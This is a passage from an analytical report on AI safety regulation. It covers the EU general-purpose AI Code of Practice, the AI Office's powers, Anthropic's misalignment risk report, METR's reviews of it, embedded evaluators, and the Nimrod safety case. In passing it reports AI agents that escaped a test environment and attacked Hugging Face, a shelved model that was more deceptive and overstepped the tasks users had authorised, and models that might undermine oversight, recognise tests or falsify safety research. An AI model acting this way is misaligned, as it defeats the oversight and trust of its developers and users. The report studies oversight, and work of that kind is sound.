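Under Measure 6.1, each company sets a Security Goal naming the attackers its security must withstand. The goal must cover insiders as well as outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

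Appendix 4 then sets out 25 objectives and attaches at least one control to each. Three examples, in shortened form:

| Objective | Listed control |
|---|---|
| prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or transit | encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip in the computer) |
| reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | limits on how many people have direct access to the weights |
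| reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company | sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |

A company may replace a control but must still meet the control's objective. If the company in the example keeps its encryption keys in a separate, sealed device instead of on a chip in each computer, it must explain in its Model Report how this arrangement still prevents unauthorised access. ISO/IEC 42001 is more lenient because an organisation may exclude a control that it can show it doesn't need.

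A company that adopts every listed control must still describe in its Model Report how its security meets the Security Goal, so a company that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service will probably need more than the listed controls. The controls are task duties, and a company that departs from one takes on a justification duty instead.

Some objectives are worded too loosely to rule out weak substitutes. Encryption with 256-bit security is a definite level of protection, but "reduction of the risk of malware infection" is not, and almost any substitute reduces that risk a little. One of the Code's recitals refers to alternatives with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", but Measure 6.2 requires only that the substitute achieve the objective. The AI Office could reasonably apply the recital's stricter wording, because signatories have agreed to interpret every measure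 in light of its purpose.

Some of the controls are also loosely defined. Appendix 4 lists sandboxes without specifying how hard they must be to escape from. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.

### A presumption about who is responsible

Measure 8.1 requires a company to define clearly who does four jobs: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The company may divide the jobs in whatever way suits its structure. But if it adopts all of the following arrangements, as appropriate for its models' risks, the Code presumes that it has complied:

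- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors them.
- A further person or committee, such as a head of internal audit, provides the assurance, with an internal audit function or its equivalent behind them.

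Smaller companies may use simpler versions, such as a single board member in place of a committee.

A company with another structure loses only the presumption. It does not breach the measure or have to show that its structure is equivalent to the list. If the head of research in the example also monitored the risks of the company's models, the third arrangement would be missing. The company might point to a strong board committee that checks the head of research's work, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was enough.

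The presumption avoids disputes over organisational structure, but a provider can easily satisfy it with a committee that rarely challenges anyone. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 are meant to prevent this by requiring appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture, but neither comes with a presumption, and compliance with them is much harder to check.

### Exemption by comparison with an earlier model

Companies release many variants of their models, and a full assessment of each would repeat a good deal of work. Appendix 2 therefore lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

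1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in the risk.

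If a model passes the three tests, the company doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every systemic risk, the company also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. It may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to write the report, justify the release and explain how the model meets the tests.

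The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But models that were on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, provided that the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. An exemption can therefore rest on a model that was never assessed under the Code. This matters less each year because new flagship models will easily outscore anything from early 2025, though a small, cheap model might not.

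If a company compares ten successors with the same reference model, the errors stay small, because each successor has to stay close to the original. If it compares each one with its immediate predecessor, minor gains can add up. Suppose that each model raises the ratio in the biology trial by 3%, which the company dismisses every time as immaterial:

```
Reference model                         1.50
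Fifth successor     1.50 × 1.03^5    =  1.74
Tenth successor     1.50 × 1.03^10   =  2.02
```

The tenth successor would be in the company's risk tier, although no single step looked important. Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid such a chain, but it probably forbids it indirectly. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix elsewhere describes models that rely on the exemption as having skipped or reduced parts of it. An explicit rule requiring every comparison to be with a fully assessed model would settle the matter.

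Exemptions that rely on the same reference model all lose their support if users discover that the model is more dangerous than the company thought. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require it to withdraw the exempted models in the meantime, though the general ban on proceeding with unacceptable risk still applies.

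### Minimum evidence under a free argument

The company chooses how to argue that its risks are acceptable, but Measure 7.3 limits what it can leave out. The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, including unfavourable ones. It must also describe how the company ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities.

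The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the biology trial, a sample might be one novice's session with the model. The samples show a reader what the test involved, and because they must be random, the company is not allowed to pick flattering sessions. But five samples are a weak check for errors. If a software fault had spoiled 10% of the sessions and made the model look less capable, the chance that five random samples would miss it is 0.9^5, or 59%. The AI Office would need 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. It can ask for more, but it must do so on its own initiative.

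Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be accurate within the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the company's scenarios. As appropriate, they also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These requirements address two of the objections to the biology trial, the novices' clumsiness and the tested version's refusals. A trial with those faults might not meet the Code's standard, so the company can no longer leave them for a critic to raise.

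Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it counts as a similarly safe model or the company searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. A company that found nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which makes it harder to argue that it is. Under Measure 7.4, a company that used outside evaluators must explain why it chose them and attach any reports they are willing to share. A company that used none must explain why an exception applied. The sample summary for California stated only that no outside evaluators took part, whereas the Code would also require a reason.

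Evaluators must have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests competently, and Samwald and colleagues add that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This figure is a guideline, so a company may comply with the Code by allowing 12 days for a routine automated test, and may fall short by allowing only 20 for a new kind of trial with 500 people. In practice the figure probably works as a default, because a company that gives its testers less time will expect the AI Office to ask why.

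### Incident deadlines

Measure 9.3 leaves much less room. If a company's model was involved in a serious incident, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within a set time:

| The model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
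| a person's death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It cannot justify reporting on day 9 instead of day 5 by arguing that the delay did not reduce safety. The Code allows exceptions only through the phrase "save in exceptional circumstances", which it does not explain.

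Before the five-day reporting deadline starts to run, someone must still judge whether a breach was serious and whether the company has reason to suspect its model. The attack on Hugging Face would plausibly have fallen under this deadline, since the reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. But the five days start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a strict deadline is of limited use if the company monitors its models badly. OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its model's involvement days late.

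### How the drafts became less prescriptive

Earlier drafts were meant to contain far more fixed requirements. The law firm Heuking (2025) describes a plan to break each measure into sub-measures with performance indicators. In its example, the measure is for a provider to have a copyright strategy, and the sub-measures are to draft, update and publish it. The indicators are that the strategy exists as a document, that the provider records all changes and that a summary is on its website.

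The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which appeared on 11 March, dropped the indicators and made the reporting commitments more precise. LexisNexis (2025) described it as a shift from prescriptive rules to results. One of the drafters' stated principles was to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, so that companies could not easily get around the measures. Heuking's example illustrates the problem, because a worthless strategy could have met all three indicators. The drawback of the change is that an outsider can check an indicator in minutes but needs expertise to judge a justification.

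Industry had pressed for this kind of change. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for measures that were "outcome-oriented and less prescriptive". Several of its objections can be compared with the final text:

| Objection to the second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|
| a set percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment | "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power, with no percentage |
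| detailed rules for protecting weights | detailed controls, which companies may replace |
| six-monthly reports on the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it | a framework assessment at least every 12 months, and six-monthly updates of some Model Reports |
| "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | "adequate free access", including to the version with the fewest safeguards |

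The companies got most of what they wanted on the first point and less on the others. The security requirements changed again after the third draft, which had called for protection at level 3 or higher on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The final Code lets each company write its own Security Goal, but the goal must still cover insiders and non-state attackers, the adversaries named in the draft, so this is a smaller retreat than it appears. The exemption for similar models seems to have grown. In *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed relief for models derived from others, whereas the final text does not require the new model to be derived from the reference model.

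Companies still objected to the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another submission in the register, called some of its provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and beyond what the act requires. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*, the final version cut detail on frameworks and relied more on general principles. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish, because the drafters received 336 responses to their survey on the second draft alone and had their own reasons to distrust indicators.

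### The Commission's checklist for Commitment 8

Guidance is now restoring some of the lost detail. On 28 October 2026, the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The study interprets the measure by its wording, legal context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses the results to set out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

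The need is greatest for Measure 8.1, even though it is the one measure that lists arrangements a company can adopt to comply. The listed arrangements include vague phrases such as "suitable members" and "external assurance as appropriate", and a company that chooses another structure has little guidance. A checklist helps both kinds of company. It may also narrow their choices, because a legal department with a list from the Commission will seldom recommend anything else.

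The checklist does not amend the Code, so a company that misses an item has not automatically broken its commitment. The checklist could still affect signatories, because they have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the act. If the office starts to use the checklist in its reviews, companies will have to explain their departures from it. An open measure would then work much like Appendix 4, which sets a default but permits a justified alternative.

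The AI Office is doing something similar with outside evaluators, who under Appendix 3 must be "adequately qualified". In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would depend, among other things, on whether an evaluator is free from the provider's financial influence. A company that must now explain its choice of evaluator in words could one day cite a score instead. The office says its position may change.

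The office is still gathering ideas about evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, asks how long such evaluations should last and whether public qualification tiers should play any role.

Guidance on the tests themselves is less settled. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes, to which the EU belongs, completed its first best-practice document on evaluation in July. The document's contents do not automatically count as "best practice" under the Code, which defines the term as what providers of such models accept among themselves. For biological risk, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that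 providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their evaluations are difficult to compare. If one company reports a ratio of 1.5 for novices and another reports 1.5 for biology students on an easier task, the AI Office has no common scale for comparing the two results.

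## Who examines the companies' arguments

In the EU, the AI Office is responsible for judging whether a company's safety argument is sound. An ISO auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty after a violation, but neither is responsible for judging the argument itself. Outside the EU, the people who have examined these arguments most closely are the companies' own safety staff and evaluators the companies invited.

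### What the AI Office can do with a Model Report

The EU AI Act gives the Commission four powers over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

| Article | Power | In the biology example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | request documents and other information necessary to judge compliance | ask for the records of all 500 sessions, and the date on which the team chose between the limits of 1.95 and 2.05 |
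| 92 | evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and even its source code | run a new trial with people who are good at prompting |
| 93 | request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | request the safeguards of the company's biology tier |
| 101 | fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | fine the company up to €15 million |

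A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaches the act, gives misleading answers, refuses access to its model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine for the company in the example is more than fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

The office's stronger powers are conditional. It may evaluate a model only if the documents it obtained are insufficient for judging compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risk at EU level. It may request safeguards against such a risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A badly argued Model Report is therefore a reason to ask questions, and perhaps to fine the company for breaching Article 55, but it does not by itself entitle the office to request better safeguards. Once a model is on the European market, the Commission has to build a case, whereas under Defence Standard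 00-056 the contractor has to persuade the ministry.

Many disputes will probably end before the office requests a measure. The office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

An evaluation by the office could also help the company. Suppose the office repeated the biology trial with 500 new novices and got the same success rates. Together, the two trials would give a narrower interval:

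```
standard error   =  sqrt(1/150 - 1/500 + 1/100 - 1/500)  =  0.113

95% interval     =  exp(0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.113)
                 =  about 1.20 to 1.87
```

The whole interval would now lie below the tier at 2, at least on the day of release. But if the office recruited skilled users and found a ratio of 3, the company would have to explain why its own trial had produced a much lower ratio.

### The first months of enforcement

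The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

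The office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The whistleblower tool may be as useful as the power to demand documents, because an official who does not know that a team calculated two limits will not think to ask which it calculated first.

Almost nothing about the Model Reports is public. The AI Office does not appear to have published any of them, or to have disclosed how many it has received or whether it has rejected a justification. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have paid a fine under Article 101. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI Office is supervising providers carefully or hardly at all.

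Companies have described their compliance in more general terms. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code. Such an outline can show that a company has a practice for each commitment, but it cannot replace the detailed reasons for accepting a particular model's risks. Signatories give those reasons to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full.

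European authorities have also had to wait for access to models. On 10 September, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received the access rather than the AI Office, and there appears to be no public record of the AI Office testing the model. The wait began before the Commission could enforce the rules, so it is weak evidence of how the new powers will work. Still, three months is a long time in this industry, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the office to examine a model.

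### Reports that are hard to compare

GovAI, a research organisation, traces the difficulty of comparing companies' biological risk evaluations to the discretion that providers have over how they evaluate, document and communicate the risk. The choice of reporting format alone makes a difference. These three results all come from the trial in the example:

```
Ratio of success rates    0.30 / 0.20                  =  1.5
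Ratio of odds             (0.30/0.70) / (0.20/0.80)    =  1.71
Difference                0.30 - 0.20                  =  10 percentage points
```

All three are correct, and researchers use them all. If one company's tier starts when a model doubles the success rate and another's starts when it doubles the odds of success, the second tier is stricter for this task, but a reader who sees only the number 2 would think they were equal. GovAI's five priority recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps.

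Another gap concerns "trusted access" programmes, in which a company gives vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version of the model with fewer refusals. GovAI finds that evaluations have focused on the standard version. A trial with 500 novices provides little evidence of what a trained biologist, or someone who stole the biologist's account, could do with a less restricted model.

GovAI also finds that outsiders can see little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after deployment. It wants companies to report how well their safeguards resist misuse and to name a response to each capability threshold. Companies could adopt much of this now, but some recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the Code.

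A standard format would not reveal every choice behind a number. Martino Lena, who proposes a public taxonomy of companies' judgement calls, takes an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous requests during capability tests, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have complied. Suppose a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the testers leave them out. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it, but Lena objects that OpenAI did not mark it as a choice about which error to prefer, rather than a technical detail.

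Better measurement could not settle some of these choices. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI still released Astra and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. The acceptable loss of monitoring depends partly on how much risk the company is willing to impose.

Under the proposal, the AI Office would maintain a list of the steps at which such choices arise, and each company would record its decision and the principle behind it. The office could then see which companies are consistent outliers. Officials would know from the list where to look, but a company could still give a bland principle for every entry, and somebody would have to challenge it.

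### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

The best public test of a company's safety argument comes from outside the EU process. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by falsifying safety research results.

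The section covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic already had Model 2 before ENISA gained access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's previous rating was "very low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims:

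| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the models have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they can undermine the oversight on which the company relies | unlikely |
| 2 | expected harm from known misalignment | low |
| 3 | severe misalignment that is present across most situations and that nobody has noticed | very unlikely |
| 4 | expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations | low |
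| 5 | safeguards would prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | likely |
| 6 | safeguards would prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | somewhat likely |
| 7 | the company has considered enough ways in which harm could happen | sufficient |
| 8 | risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | low |

Anthropic's report is much closer to a safety case than anything California requires. Its claims break down into narrower ones with their own evidence, and a section on limitations lists four possible defeaters, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and admissions that a company writing only to reassure would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights an instance in which unmonitored and unrestricted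 agents had access to sensitive resources.

Much of the argument depends on Claim 1. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment in earlier models, and treats this as evidence that they were not severely misaligned. That inference works only if a misaligned model would have been bad at hiding its misalignment. If Claim 1 is false, claims 2, 3 and 4 also lose much of their support, so the eight claims protect against error less than eight independent claims would.

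### METR's review of the argument

On 20 October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusion.

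Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This last criticism goes to the heart of the argument, because a finding of low risk is informative only if the method would have given a different answer had the risk been high. The following numbers are invented:

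```
Chance that the risk is high, before the assessment       10%
Chance of the finding "low" if the risk is low            95%

A method that would miss a high risk 80% of the time:
    0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95)  =  8.6%

A method that would miss a high risk 10% of the time:
    0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95)  =  1.2%
```

After a finding of "low" from the weaker method, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 10% to 8.6%. After the same finding from the better method, it falls to 1.2%. An assessment that uses the weaker method could be just as long and carefully written.

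An argument from limited capability also weakens as models improve. It may be sound for the models of July 2026, but Anthropic released a newer model before the review came out. The EU Code would require a company relying on such an argument to name the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail, and a jump in capability would be an obvious one.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails can help someone evade it. But the omission made the public version more reassuring than the full one, and readers could not have discovered this themselves. The EU Code's public summaries could have the same effect, though the AI Office receives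 the full report.

A review of a document is also limited by what the document's writers know. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and the company retroactively worsened its rating for part of the chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and a careful reviewer of its previous report would have had no reason to notice it either.

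### Right conclusions and weak arguments

METR has repeatedly accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's while criticising the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its models performed in use. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

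The review had some effect, even though METR had no power to stop a release. METR published a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

In November, METR returned to automated research with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement matters because a threshold is supposed to trigger a response before the risk becomes high. If the company that sets the threshold also decides whether its models have crossed it, it can easily decide a close call in its own favour.

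A company can still proceed after an unfavourable review. The latest version of Anthropic's policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk, a change that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a review verdict of "far from adequate" does not oblige Anthropic to take any particular action.

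Some evaluators doubt that they should be grading these arguments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, would prefer outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then judge both the company and the evaluator, and a lenient evaluator would be easier to spot. She concedes that companies' trade secrets will prevent full transparency.

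The companion study to METR's November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how large that obstacle is. The evaluators state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, and perhaps a safety concern too, but it leaves the public having to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, unable to examine the reasoning behind either.

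### Evaluators inside the companies

METR wrote its November reports under a new arrangement. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

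OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes an agreed scope for each. The right to publish differs from one arrangement to the next:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal report | veto or redact them |
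| METR's team inside Anthropic | roughly what employees see | require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | what the agreed scope covers | redact confidential information and request a delay |

Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto. This is a real gain, although the November redactions show how much a company can remove without one. It may be as important that METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, because readers then at least know that part of the evidence is missing.

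Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Rules for financial auditors would treat some ties of this kind as conflicts of interest.

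METR has published harsh verdicts on Anthropic's arguments, in one case while Anthropic still had the right to veto them. This is evidence against the charge that METR simply approves whatever the company writes. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions about the level of risk, so nobody has seen what would happen if it disagreed.

Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside a bank alongside its employees. But bank examiners represent an authority that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic with the company's permission, which the company can withdraw.

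### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest recent case of a company rejecting its own model, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests, Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

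OpenAI gave up a planned release, apparently without being forced to by an outside evaluator or regulator. This suggests that internal review can stop a release even in a highly competitive market. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The case is weaker evidence about models that pass. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and decided what counted as falling short. A company that wanted to release a borderline model could relax any of these, and the public would probably not find out. The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's process was strict enough to stop at least one model, but not whether it would stop every model that should fail.

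### Which checks the law requires

| Check | Basis | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| the AI Office's requests, evaluations and measures | the EU AI Act | questions, restrictions and fines |
| a Model Report, and outside tests of the model | the EU Code, which is voluntary but which signatories use to show compliance with the act | the company must reassess the risk and may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
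| METR's reviews of Anthropic's report | the company's agreement with METR | publicity, and changes that Anthropic chooses to make |
| embedded assessors | company agreements and public pledges | publicity, and changes that the company chooses to make |
| OpenAI's internal alignment tests | mainly company standards | OpenAI decides whether to release the model |

The Code requires many signatories to let outsiders test their models, but not to let them examine the justification for release. That examination was the valuable part of METR's October review. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge puts some pressure on a company not to end the arrangement, but gives the evaluator no right to continue its work.

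A government could give such access a legal basis. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Companies can also bind themselves under existing law. A large developer could use the framework it publishes under SB 53 to promise outside review of its safety arguments, and California could seek a penalty if the developer broke that promise.

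A voluntary review can also trigger a signatory's duty under the EU Code to update its Model Report. If Anthropic's reports to the AI Office rely on the same methods as its public report, the office could cite METR's doubts and ask Anthropic why those doubts do not require an update.

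## Whether written arguments improve on fixed requirements

The EU Code requires more written reasoning than the other three instruments. This is an advantage only if the reasoning makes systems safer. People in older industries have disagreed for decades about whether it does, with surprisingly little evidence.

### What each approach does well

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that British regulators moved from rules to goals partly because fixed rules go out of date. A regulator can set the goal, but developers and operators usually know better how to reach it, especially when the technology changes faster than a committee can rewrite a standard. If a law required developers to test for dangerous biological capabilities with multiple-choice questions, a company could keep complying for years after its models had learned to plan laboratory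 work, though the test would not measure that ability.

A company can also meet every rule and miss a hazard. If a rule required a trial with at least 500 novices, the company in the example would pass without having to ask how much the model helps a trained biologist. It could at least address that question in a safety case.

The main argument for fixed rules is that they make the regulator's job easier. An inspector can check whether a company encrypts its weights, compare the answer with another company's, and prove a breach in court. Experts who can judge a written safety argument are harder to find, because AI companies compete to hire them. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that rules are easier to enforce, more transparent and cheaper to follow. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins have spent years developing safety case methods, yet in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*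 (2020) they count strict standards written for a single field as a credible alternative.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for two years and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

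Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. It is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The danger came from the design, which engineers had made worse in stages between about 1969 and 1989, and finding such dangers was the purpose of the safety case. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, sets out what the document got wrong:

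| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines. | They used it routinely throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others. |
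| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. At one leak per million hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce a leak every fortnight. That would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night, and the RAF never had more than a few dozen Nimrods.

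Mechanics and aircrew could have corrected most of this table from memory, but they had little part in the work. Operators at the aircraft's home base did not know the safety case existed.

Three organisations had a chance to catch the errors. BAE Systems, which carried out the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's Nimrod team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

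This aircraft would have failed a fixed rule that required fire detection wherever fuel could reach a hot pipe, but only if someone had noticed that fuel could reach the pipe, which everyone missed. A cruder rule, requiring fire detection in every compartment with a hot pipe, would have applied without anyone noticing this. For known kinds of hazard, a crude rule can be more reliable than a sophisticated analysis by people who are not paying attention.

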